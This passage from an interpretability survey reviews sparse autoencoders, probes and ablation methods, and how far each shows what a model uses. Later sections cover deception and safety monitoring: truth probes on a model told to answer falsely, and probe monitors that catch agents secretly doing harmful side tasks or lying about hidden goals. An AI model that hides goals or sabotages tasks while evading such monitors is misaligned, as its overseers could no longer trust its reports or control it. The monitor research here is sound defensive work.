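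An auditor comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might similarly look for the weights that changed most. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, a method that adds a compact update to whole matrices, then trained again while freezing the 1,000 positions with the largest changes. Average accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without freezing, so training can evidently reach about the same accuracy without those changes. This doesn't show whether a model already fine-tuned would still work if those changes were removed, because retraining lets other weights compensate.

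### Large weights with little direct effect

Some neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly change any token's logit directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes them as entropy neurons. Much of their output falls in the approximate nullspace, so they mainly act by rescaling the model's final vector, as the nullspace latents in Gemma-2-2B do.

To separate this route from the direct one, the study compares a neuron's total effect with the effect that remains when the researchers hold the rescaling factor fixed:

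share through rescaling = 1 − (direct effect) / (total effect)

Suppose ablating a neuron normally changes the output by 0.10, but by only 0.02 when the rescaling factor is held fixed. Rescaling then accounts for a 0.8 share of the neuron's effect. Neurons whose weights pointed most into the nullspace had the largest effects through rescaling. The study found entropy neurons in GPT-2 and other model families.

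An entropy neuron's large weights suggest that it matters, because training usually penalises large weights, and they would be unlikely to persist if they did nothing. But an auditor couldn't tell from the size of the weights whether the neuron changes the model's answer or its confidence in that answer.

### Massive activations

The huge values that super weights create belong to a wider class called massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. The model depends on these values because they act as almost constant terms whatever the input and draw attention to the tokens where they occur. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* traces the sudden growth of the vectors at these tokens to directions that particular layers strongly amplify.

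So the model depends heavily on massive activations, but they carry little information about a particular input. An auditor who looked for the largest activations while a model was lying would probably find the same ones as when it was telling the truth.

Massive activations can also distort a whole dictionary of SAE latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations lay along one direction, mostly because of massive activations. They trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they ablated each one. They then looked in the other SAEs for a similar latent, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

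In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important latents recurred in another SAE less often than latents in general. In GPT-2, about 47 of them had no match, whereas about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had none. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction explained the least variance, the top 50 recurred more often than latents in general.

A small example explains how such latents can seem important. Suppose the model's state is 10*v*, where *v* is the dominant direction and has length 1. An SAE could use one latent that points along *v*, or it could use two latents that each point partly along *v* and partly along an unrelated direction *u*:

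(5*v* + 8.66*u*) + (5*v* − 8.66*u*) = 10*v*

Both reconstructions are exact. But if we ablate the first of the two latents, the state becomes 5*v* − 8.66*u*. The original state had no component along *u*, and the ablation has added a large one. The output may change a lot because of this new component, which the dictionary introduced. Since any direction perpendicular to *v* could serve as *u*, another training run can produce a different pair of latents.

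Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting each latent's contribution into the part along the dominant direction and the part perpendicular to it. They ablated the top 50 latents one at a time. Across nine models, removing only the perpendicular part had 71 to 107% of the effect of removing the whole latent. The figure can exceed 100% because the loss isn't linear in the activations.

That result alone doesn't prove that cancellation is the cause, since the figure was about 106% in both Gemma models, where the top latents recurred reliably. An ordinary latent is already almost perpendicular to the dominant direction, so removing its perpendicular part removes nearly all of it. The stronger evidence comes from ablating latents together. These are the effects in Qwen-2.5-7B, in nats:

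| Latents ablated | Whole contribution | Dominant part only | Perpendicular part only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 50, one at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| 141 latents aligned with the dominant direction, all at once | 7.72 | 6.11 | 0.66 |

When the 141 latents are ablated together, their perpendicular parts mostly cancel, and most of the damage comes from losing the dominant direction. The model depends on that direction, but the effect of ablating one latent at a time mainly reflects how the dictionary happened to split it among latents. The reversal is less clear in GPT-2, where the perpendicular part still has the larger effect in the joint ablation.

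The problem also depends on how the SAE was trained. Reconstructing 10*v* takes a total activation of 20 with the two latents above, since each has to fire at 10, but only 10 with a single latent along *v*. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Limiting only the number of active latents does not favour the single latent in this way.

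In an existing dictionary, an auditor can drop the latents whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. In every model, this removed less than 4% of the latents that ever fired, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, the average effect of ablating a top-50 latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of the top 50's apparent importance had come from latents partly aligned with the dominant direction.

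The new rankings were also slightly better for choosing where to intervene. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each ranking and patched them to switch the model between "is" and "are". With the new rankings, the success rate rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 64% with either ranking. A latent that recurs across training runs can still be of little use for controlling the model.

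### When a dictionary explains 99.96% of the variance

SAE developers often judge a dictionary by the share of variance it explains:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

If one direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly and captures half of the rest explains 99.5% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Most of the information about a particular input lies outside that direction.

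This affects some public dictionaries much more than others. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the overall unexplained share. It was about twice the overall share in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the overall share in Qwen Scope. Nearly all of the gap in Qwen Scope disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded extreme activations, as the dictionary's developers had done in training.

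### An easy feature and a hard one

Even without massive activations, variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this with networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary digits to report two features through separate outputs:

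- the easy feature is the value of one digit;
- the hard feature is whether the sum of four other digits is odd.

The features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both correctly on every new example. Both had the same role in the last hidden layer, each determining one output. The researchers measured variance explained by using linear regression to predict the layer's activations from a feature's value, then calculating the share of the variance that the predictions captured. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

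A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature is not visible. Someone who studied only this plot would conclude that the network computes a single simple feature.

Lampinen and colleagues also intervened on the network. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. The network used both representations, since these edits could reverse its answer for either feature without changing its answer for the other, except with very large edits to the hard feature.

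The hard feature took a smaller edit to reverse. This follows from its lower variance if we assume each feature has two equally common values, represented by two points on a line. The variance is then proportional to the square of the distance between the points, so ten times the variance means about 3.2 times the distance. The feature that explains less variance therefore has the larger effect on its output per unit of edit.

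### Why the hard feature explains so little

The easy feature explains more variance partly because the network learns it almost at once, and features learned earlier tend to explain more variance. The variance it explains keeps growing after the network has fully learned it, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

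The other part is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Take a simpler case, whether exactly one of two digits *X* and *Y* is 1. A network could compute either of these:

- (*X* or *Y*) and not (*X* and *Y*)
- (*X* and not *Y*) or (*Y* and not *X*)

The methods give identical answers, but their intermediate quantities differ, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. If a network mixes several such methods, much of the variance its computation produces belongs to intermediate quantities, and a regression on the final answer misses it. The easy feature has no such alternatives, because all the simple ways to encode a single digit are linearly equivalent.

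To include the intermediate quantities, the researchers regressed the activations on every pattern of the digits that determine the hard feature. Four digits have 16 patterns, and any function of the digits is a weighted sum of indicators for those patterns. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance. Accounting for the difference required both the intermediate quantities and the order of learning.

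A feature's prevalence in the training data also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed all of them perfectly. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a two-valued feature with a fixed distance between its values has a variance proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often it is present. That product is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. The researchers think the rest may come from learning order, since the network gets fewer useful updates from a rare feature and learns it later.

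Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in transformers, where features reported earlier in the output also tended to explain more variance. But the bias isn't universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. The small network slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with one common algorithm and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. An auditor therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance features are always the complex ones.

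Researchers can't simply ignore variance, either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the network's two outputs, and the rest of the layer's activity is irrelevant to behaviour. Giving every direction equal weight would therefore fill the list of candidate features with noise. Interventions can separate real candidates from false ones, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods that favour high variance, so they may never test a low-variance feature. The paper suggests starting from a thorough description of behaviour, so that researchers notice when the features they know about don't account for something the system does.

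### Computing on encrypted numbers

The 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, to show how weakly representation and computation can be related in principle.

A toy version for addition encrypts a number from 0 to 99 by adding a secret random number and keeping only the last two digits. With secrets 57 and 81, the numbers 20 and 35 become 77 and 16. A computer that adds the encrypted numbers gets 93. Someone who knows the secrets can add them, drop the hundreds digit to get 38, and subtract that from 93 to get 55, the right answer. The computer has added 20 and 35 correctly, but its memory contained only 77, 16 and 93, which could equally well have come from any other pair of numbers.

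Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any computation made of additions and multiplications. If a network worked this way, the features it used could explain almost none of the variance in its activations to someone without the key, and a probe might not find them either. Altering the encrypted numbers would still change the result.

This is a thought experiment, and there's no reason to think that ordinary training produces such networks. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a similar need for efficiency may lead networks to use simpler representations. But the example does show that a network could use a feature that no simple measurement of its activations would reveal. An auditor who assumes that simple measurements are enough needs evidence that this is true for the kind of network under audit.

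### Reconstruction without the right features

SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, so they favor whatever explains the most variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation vector had 100 coordinates and was the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. The features' frequencies varied widely, as they do for SAE latents in language models. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time on average, to match the data.

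All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An auditor who compared only variance explained would have had no reason to prefer the TopK SAE.

The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. In this set-up, a feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency, and the most frequent feature fires about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss every feature in the rarer half and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. If a model represented deception with a feature this rare, high variance explained would be almost no evidence that the SAE had recovered that feature.

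Feature recovery can fail even when all the features are equally common. When Korznikov and colleagues tested this case, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted what training could change. In one, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a third, the weights that determine when each latent fires were fixed and the rest were trained.

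The version with directions near their random starts did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary JumpReLU SAE. A language model's descriptions of BatchTopK latents scored 0.88 for accuracy with this version and 0.90 with the ordinary SAE. On a test that edits one fact about a city while leaving others alone, this version matched or slightly beat the ordinary SAE. So success at an intervention doesn't establish that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

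Directions that stay near their random starting points still have considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the starting one. When the directions were completely fixed, variance explained fell to 58%, and the editing score was about 0.6 instead of a little over 0.7. Yet these fixed directions sometimes matched the ordinary SAE at identifying a concept from a single latent. With more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

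Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their artificial features were independent, unlike those in real networks, and they ran many of the comparisons on language models only once. They propose that a new SAE design should have to clearly beat their restricted versions before anyone takes its scores as evidence of real features.

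Delisle and Tan's comparison of training runs offers some evidence in favour of SAEs. Between 44% and 68% of the latents in their dictionaries had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Two sets of random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions would almost never match this closely, so training must be finding directions that depend on the data. But a direction could recur because it helps reconstruct the activations, even if no later layer uses it.

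## What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can find features that explain very little variance, because researchers train it to predict one named property rather than to reconstruct a whole layer. But there are three common ways for a probe to be accurate about something the model doesn't use:

- The probe learned the task itself. With enough examples, a flexible probe can work out the answer from almost any detailed description of the input.
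- The probe reads some other property that usually accompanies the one of interest.
- The property is present, but no later part of the model reads it.

### Probes that learn the task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for whether a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. If "cat" drew the label for adverbs, every "cat" counted as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

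| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score nearly the same on real parts of speech. But the largest can memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

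Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

Low selectivity on a control task is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the probe contributed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the activations identify the word, they already contain what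 determines its random label.

### Properties that go together

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property and that the probe isn't just memorising. But the probe could still be reading something else. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may mostly be recognising words. If similar words have similar activations and usually share a category, real labels will be easier to learn than random ones even if the model has no separate representation of grammar.

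Shen and colleagues run the probe backwards by predicting the activations from a list of known features. They then drop one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If dropping grammatical category makes no difference while word identity is still on the list, category explains nothing about the activations that the remaining features don't.

The backwards probe also puts different features on a common scale, unlike ordinary probe accuracy. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we can't conclude from this that the speaker matters more to the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the backwards probe is limited too, because it measures how much of the activations a feature accounts for without intervening on the model.

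The same confusion could easily arise in an audit. If every lie in a probe's training data came from a model that was told to lie, the probe might detect the instructions rather than the lying.

### Removing a property and watching what breaks

A model can also contain information that doesn't determine its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model picked the wrong candidate value. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the value as "present but not used". That may be too strong, since the information could have raised the right value's logit without making it the highest.

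A direct way to check for use is to remove the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the property is readable.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest label. This is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
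3. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how well it predicts words.
4. Delete the same number of random directions instead and compare the damage.
5. Supply the correct labels alongside the edited activations, retrain the output step, and check whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the deletion probably removed other things too.

These results are for BERT's last layer, when the model could see the words it was predicting. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

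| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
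| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify where phrases start and end, yet deleting that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion (p = 0.87). They concluded that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

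The phrase results support this better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The damage also follows the number of deleted directions exactly, from 738 down to 22. If we subtract the damage caused by random deletions and rank the properties again, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58. That isn't significant either, but it doesn't show that probe accuracy and damage are unrelated.

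A finding that information is "unused" also applies only to the layer where it was deleted. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and deleted phrase information from earlier layers, they found that the middle layers mattered somewhat. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read this information accurately only towards the end of the network.

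### Deleting too much, or too little

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and deletes the resulting direction. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each method needs only as many directions as there are classes, which is 41, 45 and 12 in these experiments.

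| What they deleted | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Directions found by INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Directions found by mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Directions found by LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as either of these | about 94% | about 94% | about 94% |

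In the rerun of INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results can't show that BERT uses either one. The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, do show it, because random deletions of the same size were harmless. They also suggest that BERT depends on these properties much less than INLP implied. BERT still predicts 80 to 87% of words correctly after they remove information about grammatical relations, compared with 7% after INLP. Supplying the correct labels restored full performance after mean projection and LEACE, but not after INLP had deleted grammatical relations.

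Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run and couldn't get the data for the other three properties. The most striking original finding, that BERT can do without readable phrase boundaries, therefore hasn't been retested with the better methods.

That retest is worth doing because deletion can also do too little, as Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. They used a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, built so that the answer depends on exactly two features. In a model that got 79.8% of the answers right, deleting either feature or both with INLP changed accuracy by less than half a point. Deleting the answer label itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

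The model almost certainly uses its representation of its own answer. INLP guarantees only that a linear probe fails afterwards, and Rozanova and colleagues think it removes too small a part of the activations when a property has just two or three classes (phrase boundaries have two). They suggest also keeping only the directions that the probes found and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

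### The probe's direction may not be the model's

Many studies delete even less, only the direction that one probe uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy defeats the probe, but a new probe can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though *y* remains available in both cases.

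Jiang studied small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the input so far contained an odd number of 1s. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly trained probe was almost always as accurate as before. On two such tasks, this deletion reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. When Jiang kept deleting directions, performance fell by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

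Readable information was therefore far more important than the single deletions suggested. That is expected in these tasks, because the property is the answer the networks were trained to give, but a network might not depend on the information that a deception probe reads. The erasure was also incomplete in many cases, as linear probes still did better than chance after Jiang had removed 100 directions, which was the limit.

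Jiang's check is to train a new probe on the edited activations after an ablation, which takes little enough compute to do every time. If the new probe still detects the property, the ablation didn't remove it, so neither a large effect nor a null result shows whether the model needs that property.

The probe may also have settled on a direction that the model ignores, even when the model does use the property. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to how researchers fit linear probes. If the activations vary independently along each direction, the weight that the probe gives a direction is

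weight = covariance with the property / (variance along the direction + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ = 0 and a tiny variance in the denominator can produce an enormous weight.

If a property has a standard deviation of 1 across a sample of 8,000 prompts, a direction that the model uses might have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the property, giving it a weight of 0.5. Another direction, unrelated to the property, might have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Sampling noise alone would typically give it a covariance of about 0.00011 with the property. Dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than twice that of the direction the model uses. With λ = 10,000, the weights fall to 0.22 for the direction the model uses and 0.00009 for the unrelated one.

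Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year on Llama-2-7B, using people born between 1900 and 1999. They then swapped the activation along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. For comparison, they also trained a direction so that swapping along it would produce this change.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
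| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error without any swap was also 13.7, so the most accurate probe had found a direction with essentially no effect. The researchers measured these reading errors on the data they used for fitting, which makes the unpenalised probe look more accurate than it is. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the result, because the same thing happened in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to eight tokens. In that model, the unpenalised probe's directions were almost at right angles to the ones that worked.

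Adding a penalty is an easy way to improve a probe, but it doesn't make the probe causal evidence. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength, λ, by trying interventions, and the results got worse again when λ was too large. A penalty also disfavors low-variance directions whether or not the model uses them, and some important features explain little variance.

### Tokens that hold the count and tokens that change it

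So far, the mismatch has mostly been information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions within one network. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count black shapes on a white background. The network also has a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer.

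They patched activations between an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape missing. They also trained linear probes to read the number of shapes from single tokens.

| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
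| Summary token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

At a middle layer, the researchers took the token for a shape that appears in both images and copied it from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The shape is identical in both images, but the answer surprisingly changed from 1 to 2. Copying the token the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. So the token must carry something about the rest of the image, even though a probe couldn't read an accurate count from it.

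With more shapes, the patches worked only partly. Copying one shape's token from a three-shape image into a run with only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. These tokens may therefore hold rough information about the count, or an intermediate quantity that later layers use to compute it. The probes may also have missed some of the information in the activations, since the researchers had only 750 training images for a 768-dimensional activation.

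The null result in the final layers arises because the answer comes from the summary token, so a shape's token can affect it only if a later attention layer copies something from that token. By the last layer, no later attention layer remains, however clearly the token encodes the count. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token's middle-layer value has little effect because later layers are still adding to it, though they call this explanation preliminary. They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images in one network.

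A similar split appears in models that both interpret and generate images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied how two such models solve spatial problems posed in words. Probes could read spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but no direction or subspace the researchers tested there selectively affected spatial reasoning. Partly removing a single direction from the image-generation pathway did have a selective effect, and in one of the models, BAGEL, it lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on logical tasks.

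An auditor who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layers for the shape tokens in the counting network, and the wrong pathway in BAGEL. Jiang found the same problem across the layers of Pythia-160M, a language model, after fine-tuning it to track nested brackets. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

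### A truth probe, latent by latent

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to a safety audit. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly, replying "True" or "False". Their probe, a truth direction published by Lennart Bürger and colleagues in 2024, still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

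They then asked which SAE latents the probe and the model depend on, and ranked the 16,384 latents of one dictionary in two ways:

- by how closely the latent's direction aligns with the probe's direction, |*w* · *d*|;
- by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent's activation.

The probe's top 100 latents and the model's top 100 had 12 in common. The expected overlap by chance is 0.6, so the lists are related, but someone who inspected only the probe's top 100 would miss 88 of the model's.

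Ablating latents that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers when 16 were removed and 27% when 54 were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips weren't a sign that it had broken down.

The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Shared latents then flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%. We should expect shared latents to flip more answers, because they had to score well on a gradient estimate of the model's sensitivity, and the probe-only set excluded latents that did.

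But gradients can't be the whole story, as these results for sets of 16 latents show:

| How the latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe alignment combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

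Selecting latents by gradient alone did no better than selecting them by alignment alone. Neither method accounts for how strongly a latent fires, so both lists can include latents that barely fire on these statements.

Tiwari and colleagues found the best set without using the model's answers. They trained a mask to select a small set of latents, 16 in total, that reproduces the probe's output, which depends on each latent's activation as well as its alignment with the probe. Only three of the 16 were in the top 16 by alignment. Ablating the set flipped nearly as many answers as deleting the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%.

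I think the paper's title claims more than this experiment shows. The probe direction affected the model's answers, and so did the latents that contributed most to the probe's output. But a shortcut for finding those latents from the probe's weights alone failed. Using it is like judging a weight by its size without looking at its input.

In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the ablation still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation made the model less likely to say "True" rather than more honest, so it would be wrong to call these latents the cause of its deception.

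The flip rate also varied with the number of shared latents, peaking at 31% with 96 and falling to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. An auditor who tested only the full set would have underestimated the effect of most latents in it.

Another check in the paper that deserves wider use is whether the probe's choice of latents is stable. Tiwari and colleagues rejected an alternative truth probe because changing its penalty replaced most of its top 30 latents, even though its accuracy on the training data stayed at 98% or above. There is therefore no single answer to which latents that probe relies on.

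The SAE's dictionary may also miss some of what the probe reads. For a probe that detects cheating on programming tests in another model, Qwen3-8B, 74% of the probe's signal was in the SAE's error term. Ablating the apparently relevant latents flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations.

All the main results come from one model, one layer, one dictionary and one kind of question, so we can't infer from them how often a probe's direction is causal in other settings.

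### When reading is enough

Probes can still be used as detectors, since detection needs only a reliable correlation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probing began as a way to find out what information a network contains, and that developers have since turned it into a form of safety monitoring. This monitoring adds little computation because the monitored model already computes the activations.

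*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could flag likely errors before the model had written anything, but steering along the same directions didn't correct the errors in any of the seven models. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes did. So a probe needs to beat simpler signals or work where those signals aren't available, such as before the model has produced any output.

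The correlation must also hold in situations unlike the training data, which is a harder requirement. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that this is possible. They trained probes on a dataset they built of 163,016 conversations in 28 families. Half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. They then tested the probes on AI agents doing long computing tasks. Some of the agents had secret instructions to also carry out a harmful side task.

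After each step the agent took, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". A harmful step scored higher than a harmless one 98.7% of the time on one set of agent tasks and 98.0% on another. The best monitors that read the agent's actions as text reached 97.7% and 97.6%, but used far more compute. The probes improved as the researchers added training data.

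A more demanding test used two models that the researchers had given different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, in the same words, but only one was lying. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell these denials apart. At a threshold set on the original kind of data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. However, the probe may have recognised a familiar goal rather than a lie. Such a probe would still be useful for detecting hidden goals, but it might miss lies about other things.

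These results have limits. The text monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues left out some of the strongest monitors because they refused too many requests. On one set of tasks, the probes raised too many false alarms until the inserted question mentioned a hidden side task, which an auditor wouldn't know to ask about. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, so we don't know how well the probes would work on an agent that misbehaved without being told to.

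A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a ranking score of 0.998 need not mean that a probe identifies malicious content. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when the behaviour is rare. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, a probe that caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest denials would raise about 31 alarms per thousand denials, 30 of them false.

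## Features that respond to an input and features that drive an output

An SAE has two sets of weights for each latent. The encoder weights determine which states make the latent fire, and the decoder weights set the direction it adds to the state when it fires. A latent can therefore have two roles. It responds to an input if its activation depends on something in the text, such as the word "primary". It drives an output if changing its activation changes what the model writes next.

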